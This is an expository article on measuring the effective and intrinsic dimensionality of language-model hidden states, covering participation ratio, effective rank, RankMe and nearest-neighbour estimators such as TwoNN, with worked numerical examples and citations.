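# Effective dimensionality of language-model activations as a sign of expressive capacity

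## Hidden-state trajectories and the claim made about them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes lists of numbers. Each list marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, usually hundreds or thousands. The points rarely fill that space evenly, and effective dimensionality is an umbrella term for measures of how many dimensions they use. Researchers use these measures to compare texts, layers and models, and some take a high value as a sign that a model can express more. How good a sign it is depends on which points they collect, how they count the dimensions and what they mean by "express".

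### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This starting vector is the token's embedding.

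The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design of most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. A passage of 50 tokens in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, therefore produces 1,200 hidden states of 1,024 numbers each.

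Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. They treat it as a communication channel, since one layer can add information along certain directions and a much later layer can read it there. The stream's dimensions are scarce, because a single feed-forward part typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues liken these dimensions to memory or bandwidth. Counting the dimensions a model uses is appealing because, if dimensions are bandwidth, a model that uses more of them should carry more information.

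A model's width is the number of coordinates in each of its hidden states. It is 768 in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In large models it can reach the tens of thousands. Designers fix the width before training, and no linear measure of dimensionality can exceed it.

Individual coordinates mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. The number of coordinates with large values therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. A useful count must be the same after any rotation.

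### Three data sets that share a name

Researchers use the word "trajectory" loosely, and the dimensionality they report can be that of any of three collections of hidden states. Each collection is a matrix with one hidden state per row and one coordinate per column, but the rows represent different things in each.

A token trajectory is the sequence of hidden states at one layer over the successive tokens of one text. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) defines a reasoning trajectory as the sequence of final-layer states $(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T)$ while a model writes out intermediate steps. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) records the state of the newest token at every layer at each step of generation. A LessWrong forum post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, applies the idea to input text rather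 than generated text, such as a Wikipedia passage on Charlotte Brontë.

A layer trajectory follows one token's hidden state through the layers of the model. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran them through GPT-2 medium and kept the last token's state after each layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, sampled more finely, recording the state before attention and before the feed-forward part of each layer, which gave 64 points from the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026), each trajectory has thirteen points, each an average over all occurrences of a given token in a body of text.

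A prompt cloud holds the hidden states at one layer over many separate texts, usually one state per text. Its rows have no order, so it is not a path. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used the last token of each of 10,000 sequences. They chose the last token because information in these models flows only forward, so only that token's state can draw on the whole sequence. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, built their clouds the same way from 15,000 sequences.

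| Data set | What changes from row to row | Example | Rows × columns | Most directions the rows can span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token trajectory | Position in the text | GPT-2 Large, one passage | about 450 × 1,280 | about 450 |
| Layer trajectory | Depth in the model | GPT-2 medium, one chunk | 24 × 1,024 | 23 |
| Prompt cloud | The text itself | Llama 3 8B, 10,000 sequences | 10,000 × 4,096 | 4,096 |

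The last column follows from counting. Two points span at most a line and three at most a plane, so *n* points, measured from their average, span at most *n* − 1 directions, and never more than the width. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that their lines of thought are "quasi-256-dimensional". That figure describes prompt clouds, not a single line of thought, whose 24 points span at most 23 directions. At each layer they pooled the states of thousands of chunks and kept only the 256 directions of greatest variance. The model's next-token probabilities stayed close to the originals, with an error about a tenth of the gap between unrelated inputs.

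### Variance, principal components and curved sets

Suppose the width were two, so that each hidden state could be plotted as a point on a plane. Suppose also that a few hundred of these points formed a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The cloud would spread equally far in both coordinates, so anyone who looked at each coordinate separately would conclude that the model used both equally. Yet nearly all the variation would be along the diagonal, and a single number, the position along it, would place each point almost exactly.

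The covariance matrix captures this. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates (the average squared distance from the mean), and its other entries are large when two coordinates rise and fall together. For the smudge it might be

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix, called principal components, point along the long and short axes of the smudge. The eigenvalues are the variances along those axes, here 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. The total variance is still 10, but it is now split nine to one instead of evenly. Rotating the sheet of paper changes the entries of the matrix but not its eigenvalues, as the rotation argument requires.

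Real hidden states need more columns and the same recipe. Stack *n* states as the rows of a matrix, subtract the mean of each column to get $\bar H$, and compute

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\bar H^{\top} \bar H .$$

For a model of width *d*, this gives *d* eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$, called the spectrum. Linear dimensionality is any summary of how many straight directions the variance is spread over. Anderson counts the principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance. The smudge needs two, since the first covers only 90%. The participation ratio, which uses no cutoff, is about 1.2 for the same smudge. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that this ratio equals *d* when a cloud spreads equally in every direction and 1 when the cloud is a straight line.

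An S drawn on a flat sheet does not lie along a straight line, so a linear count of its dimensions comes out between one and two. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because the distance along the curve from one end is enough to locate any point on it. Rolling up the sheet can raise the linear count towards three, but the intrinsic dimension stays at one. Estimators of intrinsic dimension usually work from the distances between near neighbours, because a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

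Language models do contain such curves. To break text into lines of fixed length, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already holds. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve with one underlying dimension, but it takes six principal components to cover 95% of their variance. In this case, at least, the few extra linear dimensions allow finer distinctions between counts. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single straight direction would not be expressive enough to keep the counts apart, while 150 separate directions would be wasteful.

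Linear and intrinsic dimension can differ by a factor of ten or more, and they can move in opposite directions. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports that shuffling text lowers intrinsic dimension and raises linear dimension. A claim that a model "uses more dimensions" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

### The claim and the meanings of expressive capacity

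Li and colleagues come close to making the claim once, when they write that "representation geometry tells us about the model's expressive capacity". A testable version of the claim is that a trained model whose activations spread over more dimensions has more expressive capacity. But "expressive capacity" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

Theorists usually use "expressive capacity" to mean architectural expressivity, the range of functions that a network of a given design could compute under some setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They establish it by construction. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023), for example, shows how to set the weights of a state space model, a rival design to the transformer, so that it follows rules that predict each word from the few before it. *Transformers as Multi-task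 Learners* (2025) surveys similar results for transformers, including proofs that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data. Activations cannot measure this kind of capacity, because they can differ between networks of the same design. *transformers resist their own architecture* tests GPT-2 Large with both trained and random weights. The tokens of a text stay spread out in the trained copy and crowd together in the random copy, although both copies have the same architectural expressivity.

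Dimension bears much more directly on readout capacity, which is how many different distinctions a linear readout could draw from a given set of hidden states. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. On a sheet of paper, this means drawing a straight line. If four dots sit at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one pair is lifted off the page into a third dimension, a flat plane can separate them. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a developed form of this idea to models while they reason, treating all the states in one category as a single object and examining how easily a linear readout can separate the objects. However, random jitter off the page would also raise the dimension count, and it would not help classify a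 fifth dot.

Most people take greater capacity in a model to mean more success on tasks. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* gives some evidence that hidden states reflect this. It finds that models whose hidden states are further apart in angle on average predict text better, and the relation is strong across several model families, including LLaMA and Qwen. But dispersion does not measure the number of dimensions. Points spaced evenly around a circle, which needs only two dimensions, have the same average angular distance as points scattered evenly in a thousand dimensions.

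Ma and colleagues use "expressive capacity" in yet another sense, to mean the intrinsic dimension of the model's table of token embeddings, which is the same whatever the text. In the models they studied, this dimension stays close to the full width, while the token trajectories often settle below ten dimensions. A model can thus have high expressive capacity in their sense even when its trajectories are very low-dimensional.

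### Two traditions

The idea that activations should spread across many dimensions owes much to neuroscience. Neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of conditions, produce high-dimensional activity from which a simple readout can draw many distinctions. Machine-learning researchers who share this view regard collapse, the crowding of activations into a few directions, as a fault. *Learning to Compress* (2025) reports that one version of a text-embedding model uses on the order of 10 effective dimensions out of 4,096 and another on the order of 100, and it treats even the second as leaving room for improvement. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the participation ratio and effective rank, a related soft count of dimensions, as low-compute routine checks for developers to use while adapting a model after its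 main training.

The opposing tradition holds that a good network compresses what it does not need. Cheng and colleagues start from this view and find intrinsic dimensions of roughly ten in models 4,096 wide, but their results are mixed. Intrinsic dimension peaks at intermediate layers, the peak is missing in untrained models, and models in which it begins earlier tend to predict text better. Li and colleagues tracked models through training and found that effective rank increased while the models memorised short word sequences, then fell as accuracy on a set of factual questions rose sharply. Their evidence suggests that a high effective rank may indicate either a rich representation or one that training has not yet compressed.

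### Why the claim needs several kinds of evidence

A high participation ratio can come from the text alone. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a far higher ratio on open-ended prompts than on prompts with one expected answer. Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's design or weights, but it may change readout capacity, because that is a property of a particular set of hidden states.

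Differences in width and size complicate comparisons between models. *When Less is More* (2026) reports effective ranks for models that compress long passages into a few vectors. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest in the comparison, effective rank rises from 857 to 1,169, while width rises from 1,024 to 5,120, so the share of the width in use falls from 85% to 23%. Whether the larger model "uses more dimensions" depends on whether one measures effective rank or its share of the width.

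Experiments separate causes better, because a researcher can change either the text or the model while keeping the other fixed, then check whether ability changes with the dimension count. These changes rarely affect dimensionality alone, since a model that loses some directions also loses the information they carried. Theoretical work avoids this problem by using idealised points, but a trained model's hidden states may not resemble them.

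Observations of models working on reasoning problems come closest to the abilities people care about, and so far they do not support a simple rule. Anderson found that the number of components that cover 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 274 in the 70-billion-parameter one on legal reasoning, but stayed at 501 on mathematics. Ma and colleagues expected compression to accompany good reasoning but found that it was not enough, since models with lower-dimensional trajectories did not consistently outperform models with slightly higher-dimensional ones.

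## Participation ratio and other measures based on variance

Anderson counts the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. Another measure of the same hidden states could have given numbers ten or twenty times smaller, because the common measures weight high-variance and low-variance directions very differently. The participation ratio (PR) is one of the most widely used of these measures.

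### From hidden states to a single number

Suppose a model of width two produces five hidden states, one for each token of a short text. Written as rows, they form the matrix

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & -3 \\ 19 & -1 \\ 20 & 0 \\ 21 & 3 \\ 23 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean of the rows is (20, 0). Subtracting it from each row leaves (−3, −3), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 1). Call this centred matrix $\bar H$. Multiplying its transpose by $\bar H$ and dividing by *n* − 1 = 4 gives the covariance matrix

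$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

the same matrix as for the diagonal smudge described earlier. Its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The PR is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{(9+1)^2}{9^2+1^2} = \frac{100}{82} \approx 1.22 .$$

If *D* eigenvalues all equal *c* and the rest are zero, the formula gives $(Dc)^2/(Dc^2) = D$, the number of directions with nonzero variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call the PR a softer count than the rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero. If ten eigenvalues equal 1 and an eleventh rises from zero to 0.01, the rank jumps from 10 to 11, while the PR rises only to 10.02.

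The PR ranges from 1 to the width. It cannot exceed the rank, so it is also at most *n* − 1 for *n* hidden states. *Intention Collapse* (2026), which computes the PR layer by layer over many prompts, treats *n* − 1 as an upper limit on any estimate made from the spectrum. Small samples bias the PR even when it is well below this limit.

Software often skips the covariance matrix and computes the singular values of $\bar H$ instead. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by *n* − 1. The divisor cancels in the PR, but omitting the squaring generally changes the result. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) states that it squares the singular values first. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, apply the same formula to the unsquared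 singular values of a weight matrix and also call the result the participation ratio.

### A form that needs no eigenvalues

The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The sum of their squares equals the trace of the matrix multiplied by itself. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} .$$

Because a covariance matrix is symmetric, the denominator is the sum of its squared entries. In the toy example, the trace is 5 + 5 = 10 and the squared entries add up to 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82, so the ratio is again 10²/82 ≈ 1.22.

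This form shows how much weak correlations matter. A model of width *d* has *d* variances but *d*(*d* − 1) off-diagonal entries, so many tiny entries can outweigh the diagonal. If all the variances are equal and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two coordinates, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)\,\overline{r^2}} .$$

Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025) make the same point about simulated neurons in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*. The dimension of the neurons' activity depends heavily on correlations that shrink as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of neurons.

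Language models have correlations of this sort. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small model with one recurrent layer, which rewrites a single state of 2,496 numbers at each token. The average absolute correlation between two coordinates is only 0.027, and the paper describes the coordinates as near-independent. But correlations of that average size would limit the PR to at most about 890 even if the coordinates had equal variances. The measured PR is 398, partly because the variances are far from equal.

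When a text has fewer tokens than the model has coordinates, computing a covariance between tokens takes less computation than computing one between coordinates. The matrices $\bar H \bar H^\top$ (token by token) and $\bar H^\top \bar H$ (coordinate by coordinate) have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so every spectral measure is the same for both. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks a token-by-token covariance through the layers of a model, although the two matrices give identical results only if the researcher subtracts the same mean in both.

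### Shares of variance, atoms and neurons

Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives the share of the variance in that direction, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. The shares add up to 1, like probabilities, and the PR becomes

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} .$$

Suppose we draw a direction at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance, $p_i$, and then draw again. The chance that the two draws match is $\sum_i p_i^2$, and the PR is the reciprocal of that chance. If one direction has all the variance, the draws always match and the PR is 1. If a hundred directions share the variance equally, the draws match one time in a hundred and the PR is 100.

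The logarithm of the PR is the collision entropy, $-\log \sum_i p_i^2$, as *BenchScope* (2026) points out. This is the order-2 case of the Rényi entropies, a family of measures of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. *BenchScope* uses the PR to estimate how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures.

The participation ratio comes from the physics of vibrating solids. Some vibrations move nearly all the atoms and others move only a few. If $p_i$ is atom *i*'s share of the squared displacement, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ is roughly the number of atoms that participate, as *Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021) explains, hence the word "participation". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, credit the measure to Bell and Dean (1970), who computed the vibrations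 of silica glass in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* and found them less extended, on the whole, than those of perfect crystals.

Neuroscientists kept the formula but applied it to the shares of principal components, which are combinations of neurons, instead of single physical parts such as atoms. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) studied the dimensionality of activity recorded from many neurons at once, and later work on neural networks commonly cites it for the PR. Language-model researchers also apply the formula to principal components.

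### Effective rank, matrix entropy and RankMe

Effective rank replaces the collision entropy with the more familiar Shannon entropy:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank has the same range as the PR, from 1 to the width, and also equals *D* when *D* directions share the variance equally. Otherwise it is larger than the PR. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this inequality from the concavity of the logarithm. For two directions the gap is small. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives an effective rank of 1.38 for a covariance with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. These have the same nine-to-one ratio as in the toy example, where the PR is 1.22. With hundreds of directions, the gap can be very large.

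Matrix entropy, or von Neumann entropy, is the same quantity before the exponential. The name comes from quantum mechanics, where the formula applies to a matrix ρ with trace 1. Dividing the covariance matrix by its trace gives such a matrix, and its entropy is

$$S = -\operatorname{tr}(\rho \log \rho) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

*Combining Entropy and Matrix Nuclear Norm for Enhanced Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) computes entropy in bits, so an entropy of 5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of 2⁵ = 32. The paper interprets higher entropy as indicating a more complex and diverse representation. However, random noise spread equally in all directions would have the highest possible entropy, so entropy alone cannot distinguish rich content from noise.

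RankMe is a score that Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, designed to assess image-recognition networks trained without labels. It also takes the exponential of a Shannon entropy, but it computes the shares from the singular values of the data matrix:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon ,$$

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Both RankMe and the effective rank of a covariance matrix go back to a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli, and "effective rank" can mean either. Since a singular value is proportional to the square root of an eigenvalue, the two can give very different numbers for the same data. The RankMe formula also does not subtract the mean. Garrido and colleagues advise using it only to compare runs of a single training method, whatever its success in predicting performance.

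Variance thresholds like Anderson's are usually 90%, 95% or 99%. Stable rank, which some papers report alongside the PR, is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

### One spectrum, many answers

Suppose a cloud of hidden states has one eigenvalue of 100 and one hundred eigenvalues of 1, with all the others zero. The total variance is 200, and the large direction holds half of it. The PR is

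$$\frac{200^2}{100^2 + 100 \times 1^2} = \frac{40{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 3.96 .$$

For effective rank, the large direction has a 0.5 share of the variance and each small one has 0.005. The entropy is 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log 200, or about 3.00, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 20. For RankMe, assuming centred data, the singular values are proportional to 10 and one hundred 1s, which sum to 110. The large direction's share falls to 10/110, and the score is about 89. Covering 99% of the variance (198 of the 200 units) takes the large component and 98 small ones.

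The table also shows what happens when the large direction disappears and only the hundred equal ones remain.

| Measure | One eigenvalue of 100, a hundred of 1 | A hundred eigenvalues of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 101 | 100 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 99 | 99 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 81 | 90 |
| RankMe formula | 89 | 100 |
| PR formula on unsquared singular values | 60.5 | 100 |
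| Effective rank | 20 | 100 |
| Matrix entropy | 4.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Participation ratio | 3.96 | 100 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 100 |

All of these measures summarize the spectrum correctly. They differ mainly because each gives the large direction a different weight. The effective rank uses its share of the variance, which is half. The PR squares the eigenvalues, so the large direction contributes 10,000 of the 10,100 in the denominator, or 99%. RankMe takes square roots of the eigenvalues, which reduces the large direction's weight to 9%.

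Squaring also limits the PR. If one direction holds a share $p_1$ of the variance, the PR cannot exceed $1/p_1^2$, because the other directions can only add to the sum in the denominator. When one direction holds half the variance, the PR is at most 4, however the rest is distributed. If the number of directions sharing the other half equally grows from 100 to 10,000, the PR stays at about 4, while the effective rank rises from 20 to 200.

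A threshold count instead depends on the chosen cutoff. For this spectrum, one component is enough to reach 50% of the variance, but reaching 90% takes 81. The count also ignores how unevenly the components below the cutoff divide the variance, so the 99% count is 99 with or without the large direction.

Real spectra usually fall off more gradually than this one. Chun and colleagues, citing the neuroscience work, report that the largest components, up to the number given by the PR, typically cover 70–80% of the variance. In the worked example, the top four cover just 51.5%. But the measures also differ widely on real data. For the single-layer language model, the stable rank is 40 and the PR is 398, while it takes 1,131 components to reach 90% of the variance and 2,099 to reach 99%. Depending on the measure, one could describe the model as using anywhere from 2% to 84% of its 2,496 dimensions.

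The measures can also disagree about which of two clouds has more dimensions. A cloud that spreads its variance equally over ten directions has a higher PR than the worked example (10 against 4) but a lower effective rank (10 against 20). The effective rank is more relevant if the low-variance directions in the worked example carry information that the model uses, and the PR is more relevant if they are noise. The spectrum doesn't show which is true.

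PR and effective rank often give similar rankings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen language models for metaphors under six wordings of the request, then converted each answer to a vector with a separate embedding model. For the original wording, the answers pooled across models had an average PR of 13.8 and an effective rank of 43.7, but the two measures ranked the six wordings in nearly the same order.

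### What leaves the PR unchanged

Rotating the whole space changes neither the PR nor any other measure computed from the eigenvalues. Multiplying every hidden state by the same constant $c$ also leaves the PR unchanged, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by $c^2$ and this factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The PR therefore depends on the shape of the cloud of hidden states and not on its size.

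A high PR therefore doesn't always mean that answers are varied. In the metaphor experiment, each model's answers were most alike on the topic "time", with an average cosine similarity of 0.854, and 80.5% of all the answers compared time to a river. Yet "time" had the highest within-model PR of the twelve topics. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the small remaining differences among the river metaphors pointed in many directions.

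The PR doesn't depend on the order of the rows either. Shuffling the hidden states of a token trajectory changes the path but not the covariance, so the PR stays the same. The covariance also omits most of the cloud's shape. For example, points around a circle and points scattered over a disc can have the same covariance matrix, and hence the same PR of 2.

### What changes it

Centring matters most when the cloud lies far from the origin. In the toy example, without subtracting the mean, the offset of 20 dominates and the PR falls from 1.22 to 1.02. In the single-layer model, the mean state has a length of about 107 and a typical state about 132, so the offset accounts for roughly two thirds of the average squared length. The bound above implies that the uncentred PR would be less than 2.5, whereas the centred PR is 398.

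Skipping the step of subtracting the mean can also raise the PR. Points spread along a straight line have a centred PR of 1. If their mean is offset from the origin at right angles to the line, by a distance equal to their standard deviation, the uncentred PR is 2 because the formula counts the offset as a second direction.

Researchers also have to choose which mean to subtract. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each coordinate's mean over all inputs, which is the usual choice and the one used here, from subtracting each input's mean over all coordinates. The two generally give different dimensions. When a data set covers many texts, researchers can either centre each text separately and average the resulting dimensions, or pool all the hidden states and subtract a single mean. Pooling includes the differences between texts as well as the variation within them, but the pooled dimension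 is not simply the sum of the dimensions measured for each. In the metaphor experiment, the effective rank averaged 17.4 for the answers of a single model and 6.5 for the fifteen models' average answers, but was 43.7 for the pooled data.

Rescaling individual coordinates also changes the PR. Some researchers standardise their data, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that a few very large coordinates do not dominate. For the worked spectrum in a space of 101 coordinates, standardising raises the PR from 3.96 to 101 if the large direction lies along one coordinate, because all the eigenvalues become equal. If the large direction instead runs evenly across all the coordinates, they already have the same variance, and the PR stays at 3.96. The two clouds are rotations of each other, so standardising removes an attractive property of the PR, its independence from the choice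 of axes.

The effect of standardising varies between models. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, did not use the PR, but it measured its results with and without standardising. Standardising cut one measure of overlap between words and their grammatical classes from 0.0234 to 0.0055 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only from 0.0036 to 0.0035 for a model of similar size from the BabyLM family.

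### The same formula on a single vector

Some papers use the name "participation ratio" for a different quantity. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that receive their instructions, such as the class of object to draw, as a single vector. They put the absolute values of the vector's coordinates into the PR formula in place of the eigenvalues. For the generator REPA, the result was 17.7 out of 1,152 coordinates.

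When applied to the coordinates of a single vector, the participation ratio measures sparsity, the extent to which a few coordinates hold most of the vector's total size. It doesn't measure variance, since a single vector has no spread. The score also depends on the choice of axes. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, but rotating it to (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same length, raises the score to 4. This use is closer to the original one in physics, which counted atoms and where the choice of axes was not arbitrary.

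Vectors can score high on this measure even when they hardly differ from one another. Pham and colleagues found the highest score, 496 out of 1,024, in a model that generates images of people in chosen poses. Each instruction vector used about half its coordinates, but the vectors for different people and poses pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9998.

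## Intrinsic dimension estimated from distances between neighbours

A curve can have as high a participation ratio as a cloud that fills the space. Take the closed curve

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 50t,\ \sin 50t),$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 2π. It lies in a space of 100 dimensions. Every coordinate has variance ½ and no two coordinates correlate, so the covariance matrix has 100 equal eigenvalues, and the PR and the effective rank are both 100. Yet the intrinsic dimension (ID) is 1, because $t$ alone locates any point on the curve. The curve manages this by winding a great deal. It is about 1,300 units long, although every point on it lies only 7 units from the origin.

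An estimator needs near neighbours to find that this curve has one dimension rather than 100, and how near they are depends on the sample size. Twenty random points on the curve would mostly lie about 10 units apart, much like points scattered through 100 dimensions. With 10,000 points, each point's nearest neighbours lie along the curve, about a tenth of a unit away or less.

### Counting points as a ball grows

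Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours found if the data lie on a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In *d* dimensions the volume of a ball grows as $r^d$, so doubling the radius multiplies the count by $2^d$, which is about a million when *d* is 20. Most estimators of intrinsic dimension infer *d* from neighbour counts or distances using this relation.

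Correlation dimension is the most direct way to estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between points. Let $C(r)$ be the fraction of all pairs of points that lie closer together than $r$. If $C(r)$ grows as $r^d$, a plot of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. Jaca, Török and Benedek applied this method in *Chaos in reason* (2026) to the token trajectories of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. One difficulty with such data is that many close pairs are just successive tokens. Another is that real plots can have more than one straight stretch. When Levina and Bickel tried the method on 481 video frames of a rotating hand in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), one straight stretch gave a dimension of 19.7 and another gave 3.9.

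### TwoNN

The TwoNN estimator, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced, needs only two distances per point. Let $r_1$ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest, and $\mu = r_2/r_1$ their ratio. Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. Then the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre is the volume of the smaller ball divided by that of the larger, which is $(1/m)^d$. But the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ exactly when the ratio $\mu$ exceeds $m$, so

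$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad m \ge 1 .$$

The main attraction of the method is that the distribution of the ratio doesn't depend on the density, provided the density changes little within each small neighbourhood. Facco and colleagues derive the same law another way. They show that the volume of the ball out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and second neighbours are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, and that the ratio of shell to ball is $\mu^d - 1$.

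Taking natural logarithms gives $P(\log \mu > s) = e^{-ds}$, an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The dimension is therefore the reciprocal of the average log-ratio:

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i} .$$

Suppose five hidden states have ratios of second- to first-neighbour distance of 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.13. The logarithms of these ratios are about 0.010, 0.020, 0.039, 0.058 and 0.122, which add up to 0.249, so the estimated ID is 5/0.249, or about 20. Replacing *n* = 5 with *n* − 1 = 4 removes a small-sample bias and lowers the estimate to 16, but this correction hardly matters with thousands of points. At an ID of 20, the second neighbour is typically only a few percent further away than the first.

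Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms instead of averaging them, and discard the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can distort the fit. On a 20-dimensional data set with many extreme points, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

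### Wider neighbourhoods

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator came before TwoNN and uses more neighbours. If $r_j$ is the distance from a point $x$ to its *j*-th neighbour, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})} .$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate of *d* at $x$ is the value that makes the observed distances to its *k* nearest neighbours most probable, assuming points fall at random with constant density around $x$. With *k* = 2 it reduces to $1/\log\mu$, the single-point version of TwoNN, where $\mu$ is the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first.

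The final step is to combine the estimates from all points. Levina and Bickel averaged the values of $\hat d_k(x)$, but MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that one should average the inverses and then invert the result. For the five ratios above, averaging the estimates directly would give 40 instead of 20, because the ratio of 1.01 alone gives an estimate of about 100. With the 10 to 20 neighbours that Levina and Bickel used, the theoretical overshoot is only 5.6% to 12.5%.

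GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, compares two neighbours that may both be far down the list. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, usually take the $n_1$-th neighbour and the one twice as far down, $n_2 = 2n_1$. The ratio $\mu$ of their distances then has the probability density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{n_1-1}}{B(n_1,n_1)\;\mu^{(2n_1-1)d+1}},$$

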